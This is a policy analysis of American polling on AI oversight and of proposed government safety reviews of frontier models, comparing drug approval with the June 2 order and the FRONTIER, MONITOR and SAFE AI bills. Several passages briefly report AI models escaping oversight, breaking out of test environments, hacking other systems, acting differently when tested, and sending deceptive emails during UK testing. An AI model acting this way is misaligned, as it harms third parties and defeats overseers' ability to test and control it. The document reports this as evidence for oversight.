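Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) lists a March Ipsos poll in which 66% agreed that AI development needed to slow down. This is close to AP-NORC's 64%, but it doesn't show that opinion held steady, because the polls asked different kinds of questions. Ipsos asked whether people agreed with a statement, while AP-NORC had them choose among "too fast", "about right" and "too slow". Opinion could easily have changed despite the similar percentages.

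AIPI's earlier results have the same limitation. In June 2024, it surveyed 1,481 voters about four approaches to AI policy, from pausing the technology to letting companies develop it freely. AIPI's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* reports that 80% preferred mandatory safety measures, under which companies could release new models only after a government oversight board certified that they had accounted for extreme risks. Support was 84% among Democrats and 76% among Republicans.

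This policy goes further than the formal review in question 15, since certification by a board amounts to licensing. The result is good evidence that strict oversight was popular well before Mythos. AIPI said the question forced voters to choose, but it also reports that 24% preferred to let companies regulate themselves, and 80% and 24% add up to more than 100%. Either voters could favor more than one approach, or the figures come from different questions. The 80% therefore can't be compared with the 73% in the later Transformer poll or the 68% in June 2026 to show a fall in support.

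### Doubts about the reviewer

People who want the government to oversee AI often doubt that it will do the job well. In a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,064 adults from May 13 to 15, two-thirds thought government policy would probably or certainly not ensure that AI is used appropriately. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that most Democrats and independents took that view, while Republicans were divided. These figures are compatible with Annenberg's, since people who expect the government to fail have good reason to complain that it has done too little.

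Trust in the Trump administration to regulate AI is low. In a December 2025 poll for the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, Morning Consult asked 1,800 people how much they trusted the administration to regulate AI in a way that protects the public. Thirty-six percent trusted it a great deal or a fair amount, and 55% trusted it little or not at all. In AP-NORC's September survey, 31% approved of how Trump was dealing with AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) put disapproval at 67%.

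The poll with no named sponsor, from the same month, found 19% approving, 52% disapproving and 29% "not sure". AP-NORC's two figures leave almost nobody undecided, which seems to account for much of the difference between the polls. Many people apparently had no settled opinion of Trump's AI policy but would give one if pressed.

The Democrats have no clear advantage either. In AP-NORC's survey, 23% trusted the Democratic Party more on AI, 21% the Republican Party and 39% neither. Rasmussen Reports found a significant Democratic lead that month, but a New York Times/Siena poll found a small Republican one (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, Axios). Because so many people trust neither party, a lead could easily depend on how a pollster handles that answer.

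By international standards, Americans also have little trust in their government to regulate AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that people in Southeast Asia trust their own governments the most to do this, while people in North America and Europe are more skeptical.

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) is the fullest study of support for oversight alongside trust in institutions. The researchers surveyed 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 through a panel run by RAND, a research organization. Respondents rated how important it was for "a responsible entity", such as the US government or a non-profit, to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. On a ten-point scale, 78% gave a 6 or higher, and 48% gave a 10.

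The researchers then asked whom respondents would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among the named institutions, multinational and public-private partnerships were the most popular, ahead of private firms and the US government. Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion, but it could also mean distrust of every institution on the list. Operating an AI system is a much bigger job than reviewing one, so a person might trust the government to inspect a model without wanting it to run one.

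People who were more worried about China tended to want American institutions in charge of AI, but not necessarily the government. In a regression that accounted for age, income, sex and other attitudes, each additional point of concern about Chinese leadership in AI, on a ten-point scale, raised the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" by about 14% and the odds of choosing private firms by about 11%. People who placed more importance on monitoring were more likely to choose the government and less likely to choose private firms.

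Support for the government is higher when the only alternative is an AI company. In Verasight's poll, 49% of respondents said the government should generally have the final say in disputes over AI safety, while 15% chose the companies. Democrats and Republicans were almost equally likely to choose the government. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) likewise found that distrust of large technology companies ran across party lines. These findings explain much of AIPI's 68%.

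In the Fox News poll, 54% of voters thought the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation, compared with 51% for the federal government and 39% for the states. When Annenberg asked in the spring whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% were not sure.

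## What a formal review of an AI model could involve

Question 15 of the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) poll asked respondents about a formal government review but did not specify its design. Lawmakers would have to decide which models the review covers, who tests them, for which dangers and for how long. They would also have to set a standard and decide what happens to models that fail it. The most important choice is whether the government can refuse a model's release, since that power would make the review a licensing requirement rather than advice.

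Drug approval, which AIPI used as a comparison, has a settled answer to each of these questions, so it is a useful standard for judging the AI proposals.

### How drug approval works

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has to prove that the drug is safe and effective. The company designs the trials, pays for them and submits the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose scientists check the data and the conclusions. The FDA seldom runs trials itself.

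Before the first human trial, the company sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results and waits 30 days, during which the agency can put the trial on hold. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 100 people and looks for a safe dose. Phase 2 tests the drug on up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 usually compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients, enough to measure the benefit and detect side effects that smaller trials would miss. Most drugs that enter phase 1 never reach the market.

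The FDA takes 60 days to check that an application for a drug with a new active ingredient is complete, then aims to decide within ten months, or within six if the drug could greatly improve treatment of a serious disease. Since 1962 the law has required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from well-controlled studies. If the evidence falls short, the FDA sends the company a letter listing the deficiencies, and the drug stays off the market until the company deals with them. It also stays off the market if the FDA misses its deadline.

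The FDA continues to scrutinize drugs after approving them. Companies must report serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days, and the FDA can demand new studies, require new warnings or withdraw its approval. Trials done before approval sometimes miss risks. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a later trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

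### Where AI models differ from drugs

A reviewer can't test a frontier model as a whole and has to pick a few dangers to look for. The model can write software, answer medical questions and plan experiments, and its developer can't list everything people will do with it. A drug has a stated use, so a trial can measure whether patients with a particular disease get better.

The tests for those dangers are still crude. Suppose a reviewer sends a model *n* harmful requests and it refuses them all. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and at 95% confidence the highest rate consistent with that result is about 3/*n*. So after 3,000 refusals in a row, the model could still fail once in every 1,000 requests. At that rate, a million such requests a day would produce 1,000 failures a day. The rate in actual use could be even higher, because the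 calculation assumes that the test requests resemble real ones, and attackers look for requests that nobody has tried.

A poor score can mislead too. A model that does badly on a hacking test may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the instructions and tools that bring it out. The model may also behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. Drug trials don't have quite this problem, because a drug can't detect a test.

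A drug company needs the FDA's consent before it tries a new drug on people, but an AI developer can use a new model internally long before releasing it. A review that begins when a model is ready for sale would miss whatever happens during that internal use. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and other groups cited cases of models escaping human oversight and asked for models to be examined before they are deployed "both internally and externally".

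Developers also keep changing their models after release, whereas an approved drug keeps the same active ingredient. A reviewer has to decide which changes are large enough to require a new review. If every update requires one, there will always be more updates waiting for review, but if few do, people may soon be using a model that has little in common with the one that was reviewed.

Finally, Merck could withdraw Vioxx from sale, and a developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off. But some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can then copy and modify the model, and nobody can collect all the copies, so monitoring after release can reveal harm but can do little to stop it.

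### The June 2 order and CAISI's agreements

The June 2 order set up a review that covers only models' ability to carry out or assist cyberattacks, leaving out biological weapons and loss of human control. The text in the Federal Register gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects government communications, decides which models cross the threshold. Outsiders cannot check the process because it is classified, and even developers receive the assessments only "as appropriate".

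The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would count as covered. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who receive the model early. The 30 days come before release to those partners, and public release comes later, so a company that took part fully might keep a model from ordinary customers for much longer than a month.

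The order sets no safety standard that a covered model must meet, and a developer that gives access remains free to release the model whatever the government finds. The order adds that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The section itself therefore creates no power to impose such a requirement, but it does not ban one, and it leaves open whether officials could claim that power under some other law.

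Companies can face pressure to take part even when a review is voluntary. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the law firm Skadden, notes that the order contains no penalty for declining. But it warns that companies that decline may be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts, early access to federal cybersecurity resources or a place among the trusted partners. That could be a strong reason to volunteer for a company with large federal customers.

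The government was already testing models before the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, works with developers under voluntary agreements. It signed the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute. Those agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release, but no power to delay their release.

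Under this voluntary arrangement, CAISI found two security flaws in 2025 in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI program that operates websites for its users. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker impersonate a user online. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. This is about as well as voluntary review can work, but the fix cost OpenAI little and the flaws would have embarrassed the company. A developer might be much less cooperative if fixing a problem meant holding back a profitable model.

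The June 2 order does not mention CAISI. It gives the NSA the decision about covered models. The Commerce Department takes part through the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, who is one of several officials the lead agencies must consult.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to let the government test covered models. According to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, developers would not need the government's approval or have to fix any problems it found. The NSA director would share guidance, which companies could ignore. King & Spalding calls this design, which public debate tends to overlook, "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime".

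### The FRONTIER Act and private verifiers

By early December 2026, Congress had three more ambitious proposals to consider. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

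The FRONTIER Act came first. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23 with two more members from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The revised bill still relies on independent verifiers and has no binding federal safety standards. The July version describes in detail how such a system could work.

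The FRONTIER Act would cover AI models that took more than 10²⁶ (100 trillion trillion) computing operations to train, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Larger developers would have more duties. All frontier developers would have to publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks by the time they deploy it. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual outside audit of whether it follows the framework. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would also need an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the government, to judge whether its framework and safeguards are good enough.

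The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the regulator raise these thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, those models would fall outside the law until Congress changed it.

The bill covers extreme harm, meaning a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model would have to contribute materially to the harm by helping to develop or release certain weapons, by committing a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. Ordinary fraud and bad medical advice would mostly fall outside the definition.

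The standard for safeguards is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A model with a 1% chance of causing a disaster that kills 10,000 people has an expected loss of 100 lives, or about $1.3 billion at $13 million per life, roughly the value US agencies use in cost-benefit analysis. If that model had hundreds of millions of users, its benefits could easily exceed that loss and meet the standard, though many people would still refuse to take the risk.

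A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, internal use or release. The verifier could not veto a release itself. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order. Under FRONTIER, the government would therefore have to show that a model is dangerous, whereas in drug approval the company has to show that its product is safe.

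Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, likes the bill because it does not fix technical standards in law, where they would soon be out of date. Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, argues that competing verifiers could keep improving their methods as the technology changes. Leaving the methods to verifiers is reasonable while AI tests are immature, since Congress would otherwise have to choose methods that researchers may abandon within a year.

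The weakness is that developers would choose the organizations that judge them and might look for lenient ones, as issuers of mortgage securities did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The July text includes conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers. It would also require the regulator to revoke a verifier's license if the models it had verified proved inadequately safe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. That threat works best when failures are frequent, because if catastrophes are rare, a verifier could do poor work for years before anyone found out.

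The bill also handles changing versions poorly. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as publishing its weights, that makes a new risk assessment necessary. This definition is nearly circular, and it leaves the regulator to decide which changes count. The regulator would have 180 days to write the criteria.

### The MONITOR Act and approval before release

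Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. The announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, promises "commonsense regulations" for the most advanced AI development. Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as a full licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. They say it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration was already doing by December, despite the disclaimer in the June 2 order.

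MONITOR is the proposal closest to drug approval, because it requires permission for a product that nobody has yet shown to be dangerous. But it is stricter in one respect, because independent organizations would produce much of the evidence, while the FDA relies mainly on the company's own trials.

In practice, a licensing system would differ from FRONTIER when the tests are inconclusive, which will be often while the methods are immature. Under FRONTIER, the developer could release the model, because the government could not show an imminent catastrophe. Under a licensing system, the developer would have to wait until the regulator was satisfied. Licensing therefore prevents more harm if the dangers are real, but it delays models unnecessarily if they are not.

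### The SAFE AI Act and government evaluators

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. According to Targeted News Service, they followed it on December 2 with a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

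Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

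Under the draft, CAISI could require developers to limit the growth of their models' capabilities and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people.

Evaluators could work inside AI companies, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. This approach suits AI better than the FDA's method because on-site evaluators could see a model before the company started using it and could follow it from version to version instead of judging one finished product.

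A formal review would also need enough skilled evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises this problem about another proposal, which would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but would not let it block them. Developers could go ahead if CAISI ran out of time, so the requirement would be only as strong as the agency's capacity. If each evaluation took one team 30 days, an office with three teams could complete about 36 a year. If five developers each released ten models or major updates a year, about 14 of the 50 would be released without evaluation. Without the deadline, those models would have to wait in a queue, as new drugs do for review.

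The secretary's emergency powers under SAFE AI would apply almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to take effect. Hashim considers that far too long given how fast AI is advancing.

| Design | Who does the testing | What a developer needs before release | Government power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | The company, whose evidence the FDA checks | FDA approval | Refusal, and withdrawal of approval later |
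| June 2 order | The government, if the developer agrees | Nothing | None under the order |
| Secure AI Act | The government | To have given the government access | None |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | A published report on the model | Temporary orders against imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Government approval | Refusal |
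| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Government tests, and compliance with government standards | An order from the Secretary of Commerce |

### Arguments for review before release

Supporters of review argue that a company that delays a release alone loses customers and may gain the public only a few weeks of safety. When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April, OpenAI matched the model's capabilities in about a month. If every company had to go through the same review, supporters say, a cautious company would lose less business to its competitors.

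The people most at risk may also have no say. Customers can decide whether to trust a chatbot with their own work, but a hospital has no such choice when an AI agent attacks its systems. Jacobs argues that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". ARI and the other signatories of the September letter add that companies have not been fully open about such incidents, and that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

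These incidents are good evidence that companies' own testing misses problems. They are weaker evidence for the review AIPI described, because some involved unreleased models. A review before wide release might have come too late to prevent those incidents, though it could have kept a model with known problems from reaching the public. The incidents much more directly support testing before internal use, which SAFE AI would require.

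The government also has classified information that companies lack, including much of what is known about how to build a nuclear weapon. Without it, a company can't easily judge whether its model's answers would help someone build one. Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration on this problem since 2024. The need for classified information is a strong reason to involve the government in tests for weapons risks, but a voluntary agreement was enough to involve it in this case.

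The argument that some releases cannot be undone is harder to answer. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no regulator can reverse the release, so the government has to act beforehand or accept the result. If a model runs only on the developer's computers, the government can at least step in after problems occur, so the case for holding back every such model is weaker.

### Red tape and slower innovation

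AIPI told respondents that review might create red tape. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry made the same complaint about the draft that preceded FRONTIER, and quotes a critic of the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements. Audits, reports and security clearances take time from the people who build the models, and large companies can afford compliance departments more easily than small ones.

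These proposals target a handful of very rich companies. A developer that barely qualified for FRONTIER's top tier would be spending over $3 billion a year on AI. If verification cost it $30 million a year, that would be about 1% of its AI spending. Small startups would fall far below the threshold, although one that builds products on a large developer's model could still suffer if a review delayed that model.

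Another reply from FRONTIER's supporters was that the bill would give developers uniform rules "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", as Representative Scott Peters put it in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. The July text would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. But none of the three proposals now overrides stronger state laws, so the red-tape objection is stronger than it was in July, because a company might have to satisfy a federal reviewer and several states at once.

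The best evidence that review slows innovation comes from drug regulation. In 1962, Congress began to require proof that new drugs work, and in 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman calculated that the number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 after it. He concluded that patients lost more from having fewer new drugs than they gained from protection against useless ones. Defenders of the law reply that the decline had begun earlier and that many of the lost drugs would not have helped anyone.

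The FDA's history also includes the best-known case for review. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly refused to approve the sedative thalidomide in 1960 and 1961 because the safety evidence was inadequate. In countries that had allowed it, thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. Delaying a product seems to have no benefit until the product turns out to be dangerous, and regulators have to decide before they know whether it is.

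How far this applies to AI depends on how long the review takes. The FDA usually aims to finish a review in ten months. Many frontier models don't remain among the best available for that long, so a review that slow would greatly damage a developer's business. A one-month review would do less harm, though Anthropic's lead in the spring lasted about a month. If all American developers faced the same delay, none would gain on the others.

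Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports a White House warning that heavy regulation could undermine American competitiveness with China. The warning has some merit, since Chinese developers would not face a formal American review and could still publish comparable models. But delaying a model's wide release need not keep everyone in the country from using it. Under the June 2 order, for example, agencies and operators of critical infrastructure would use covered models early and could repair their software before American or foreign attackers had the same tools.

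### Government control

The third objection in AIPI's questions was that officials might gain too much control. A government that can refuse to approve a model could use that power to punish a company it dislikes, or to demand that the model's answers suit the president. Publishing software may also count as speech. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code, and developers could argue that requiring a license to publish model weights unconstitutionally restricts speech.

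Recent events have made the worry about politics more concrete. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, officials at the government's testing center were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The center, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. Test results are less useful if people suspect that the White House has shaped them.

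Private verifiers would make the tests somewhat more independent of politicians, an advantage FRONTIER and MONITOR have over SAFE AI. But the verifiers would not remove politics from the decision, because the Secretary of Commerce, who serves at the president's pleasure, would still issue FRONTIER's emergency orders.

The July version of FRONTIER addresses this by requiring the secretary to give written reasons for an order, state the conditions for lifting it, and send it to Congress. A developer could challenge the order in court. The bill would also make this process the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so it would bind the government as well as the companies. Someone who fears government control might sensibly prefer this to a voluntary system in which officials can pressure a company in private without having to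 justify it.

### What "safety review" could have meant

Several of these designs fit the description in question 15. SAFE AI matches it well because government staff would test models themselves, but the bill's limits on internal use and on the growth of capabilities go far beyond anything AIPI mentioned. Respondents who took the drug comparison literally would have expected the government to be able to refuse approval, as it could under MONITOR. Others may have wanted officials to examine every advanced model and publish or share their findings, but leave the final decision to the company. Warner's Secure AI Act comes close to that.

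The June 2 order fits less well because its review is voluntary, so it offers little protection against careless companies, which can skip it. Some respondents may still have wanted something like it. When AIPI asked about required and voluntary review, 22% preferred voluntary, and anywhere from none to all of them could also have chosen "safety review" in question 15.

FRONTIER is the hardest bill to match to one of the poll's answers. Its verifiers would be private, they would assess a company's safeguards instead of clearing each model, and the government would step in only when it could show that a catastrophe was imminent. In those respects it resembles the "light-touch" option. But it would also require outside scrutiny of the largest developers, which that option did not include. A voter who had read and liked the bill could reasonably have given either answer.

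## What the federal government did after the poll

When the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) interviewed voters on June 10 and 11, 2026, the government's review of new AI models was voluntary. Over the next month, federal officials forced Anthropic to withdraw a model it had released, and OpenAI limited the release of one of its own models at the officials' request. Officials acted without a new law from Congress. By December the administration had an unpublished review framework and a public pledge from the companies to hire their own auditors. Neither is quite the formal review that 68% of likely voters had chosen in the poll.

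### The signing Trump called off

President Trump had planned to sign his order on frontier models on May 21, twelve days before he did. He called it off that day and told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it. I postponed it," according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026). A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) was blunter, saying that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". (Doomers is a dismissive name for people who fear that AI will end in disaster.)

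Between that Wednesday night and Thursday morning, Trump had spoken with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House AI czar until March. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reports that the three persuaded the White House to stop, with help from the vice president's staff and officials at the National Economic Council. The council's director, Kevin Hassett, had compared AI models to new drugs two weeks earlier.

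OpenAI supported the order they stopped, which would not have created a licensing system. Lennett described the version Trump signed in June as nearly identical, but its shorter review period was an important change. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), an earlier draft gave the government 90 days to review a model, and Sacks dropped his opposition once the limit was 30 days.

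### Two interventions in June

On June 12, the day after AIPI finished its interviews, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the version for the general public. The department used its power to control exports of sensitive technology, which can apply inside the United States because sharing controlled technology with a foreign national may legally count as an export. The public then lost access, presumably because Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals.

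The Brennan Center reports that another company had apparently warned the government about a loophole in the models' restrictions on finding software vulnerabilities. Agencies were still designing the classified testing process in the June 2 order, so it played no part in the decision.

Two weeks later, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of organizations vetted by the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" and said the government had requested it. OpenAI complied but objected to making such a process the "long-term default", according to *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk-intelligence company RANE. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, ending a restriction that had lasted twelve days.

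In June, Axios' newsletter *AI+ Government* had already described a "shadow AI policy", in which the government intervened in particular companies without clear rules. In July the policy seemed to extend to the early users of new models. Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing, the group with access to Mythos, and OpenAI ran a similar program called Daybreak. CNBC, citing two anonymous sources, reported on July 17 that both companies now needed government approval for their lists of partners. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays that report and the White House's reply that participation was "voluntary".

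### An unpublished framework

Agencies more or less met the June 2 order's 60-day deadline for a voluntary review framework. An official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was final but would not describe it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House went through it the next day with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. It did not plan to publish the framework, and the order did not require it to, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

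Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from anonymous sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national-security risk. A person familiar with the briefing said nobody had clearly defined either condition. Officials reportedly asked developers for model versions as close to finished as possible. Several officials would run the review, with no single agency in charge.

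Asking for nearly finished models makes the tests more realistic, because the government examines roughly what customers will use. But officials also see a model late, after its developer may have been using it internally for months. Under a reported rule that might help with this, models would stay in high-security environments during the review, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes this to mean the developer's employees, which would restrict internal use for up to a month. However, the order also asked for protections against insider risk, so the rule could just as well be about government employees who might leak or steal a model.

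The framework leaves out open models, whose developers publish the weights. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that it explicitly places no restrictions on these models after their release. This is a large gap, because publishing weights is irreversible. But many of the best open models are Chinese, and a voluntary American program was unlikely to attract their developers. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, said the framework was never "the right tool" for them and that the administration was still negotiating limits on Chinese models separately.

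Smaller American developers complained that they could not tell whether the framework applied to them. Some also feared that customers would come to prefer closed models that appeared to have the government's approval. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, also objected to the secrecy: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

### Whether this amounted to licensing

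None of the summer's interventions was licensing in the strict sense. The export controls were compulsory, but officials imposed them after Anthropic had released Fable. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 before its wide release, but it was responding to a request, not an order.

Together, these steps could have much the same effect as a license. OpenAI had just watched the government take a competitor's product off the market, so it had good reason to treat a request as an order. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the steps together amounted to a licensing regime, although no single step created one.

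The center is a progressive think tank, but people who usually want less regulation also support its description. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on the day of the GPT-5.6 announcement that the June order had set up a "de facto involuntary" approval system. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and thought it would become more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under President Biden.

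The evidence for a permanent system is weaker than these descriptions suggest. The government is known to have forced one withdrawal and obtained one delay. Both happened within a month, when models that could find software flaws were new and officials had no working process for testing them. The government then allowed GPT-5.6 to launch widely. The best test of whether the program is voluntary would be how officials responded if a developer released a covered model without asking them first. If they took no action, "licensing" would be an exaggeration.

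The legal basis is also weak. The June 2 order did not authorize mandatory licensing, and the Commerce Department relied on export law instead. Four days before the department acted, Heath (2026) warned in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order rested on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking. In that process, an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and gives reasons that a court can review. An AI developer whose model worries the White House has no published standard to meet and no obvious way to appeal, whereas a drug company that fails to win approval learns why.

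The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. It worries that a president could use the same methods for political ends, for example by giving one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other. This example is hypothetical, but outsiders would have trouble detecting such favoritism. Anthropic was also in a legal fight with the Defense Department over limits on military use of its models, and some people suspected the action was retaliation. Allies of the administration denied this.

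By October, basic questions about the framework were still open. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, asked which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question affects safety testing. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and recorded 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, including deceptive emails and fake accounts. If the framework blocked sharing with foreign governments, the public would lose one of the few testers that publish their findings and don't answer to the White House.

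### A stalled Congress and a voluntary accord

Formal review would need legislation from Congress, which made little progress on it before the elections. A Senate draft in September included a power to block models, and OpenAI called for mandatory rules the same month. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until members had passed AI safeguards. In late September, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked a bill that would have required developers to give the government access to models 45 days before release.

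Trump did not want a law either. Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had begun to support a coordinated slowdown of AI development, but Trump rejected the idea and treated AI as a contest with China, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

On September 29 he chose a pledge instead. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which the administration also calls an accord. They promised independent audits, a board committee to review progress, and internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended. They also said they would work to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

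The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Trump also doubted that outsiders could police the companies, because the models are so complex. Johnson, standing with him, said that technology had made the House's earlier recommendations on AI obsolete and that agreement on a law was hard to reach.

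Compared with the review described in the poll, the accord was a step back from government oversight. Companies choose the auditors who check their controls, and the government has no stated role before a release. The accord resembles the "light-touch" option that only 20% of AIPI's respondents preferred, with outside auditors added. Yet AIPI later found that three in four likely voters supported the accord. People can reasonably support outside audits and still prefer government review.

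### The deadline for outside auditors

The accord contained no dates. A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, took over the follow-up and adopted a charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Putting an intelligence chief in charge is close to the opposite of what Trahan, the Democrat behind the FRONTIER Act, wanted. She had argued in August that oversight of AI belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

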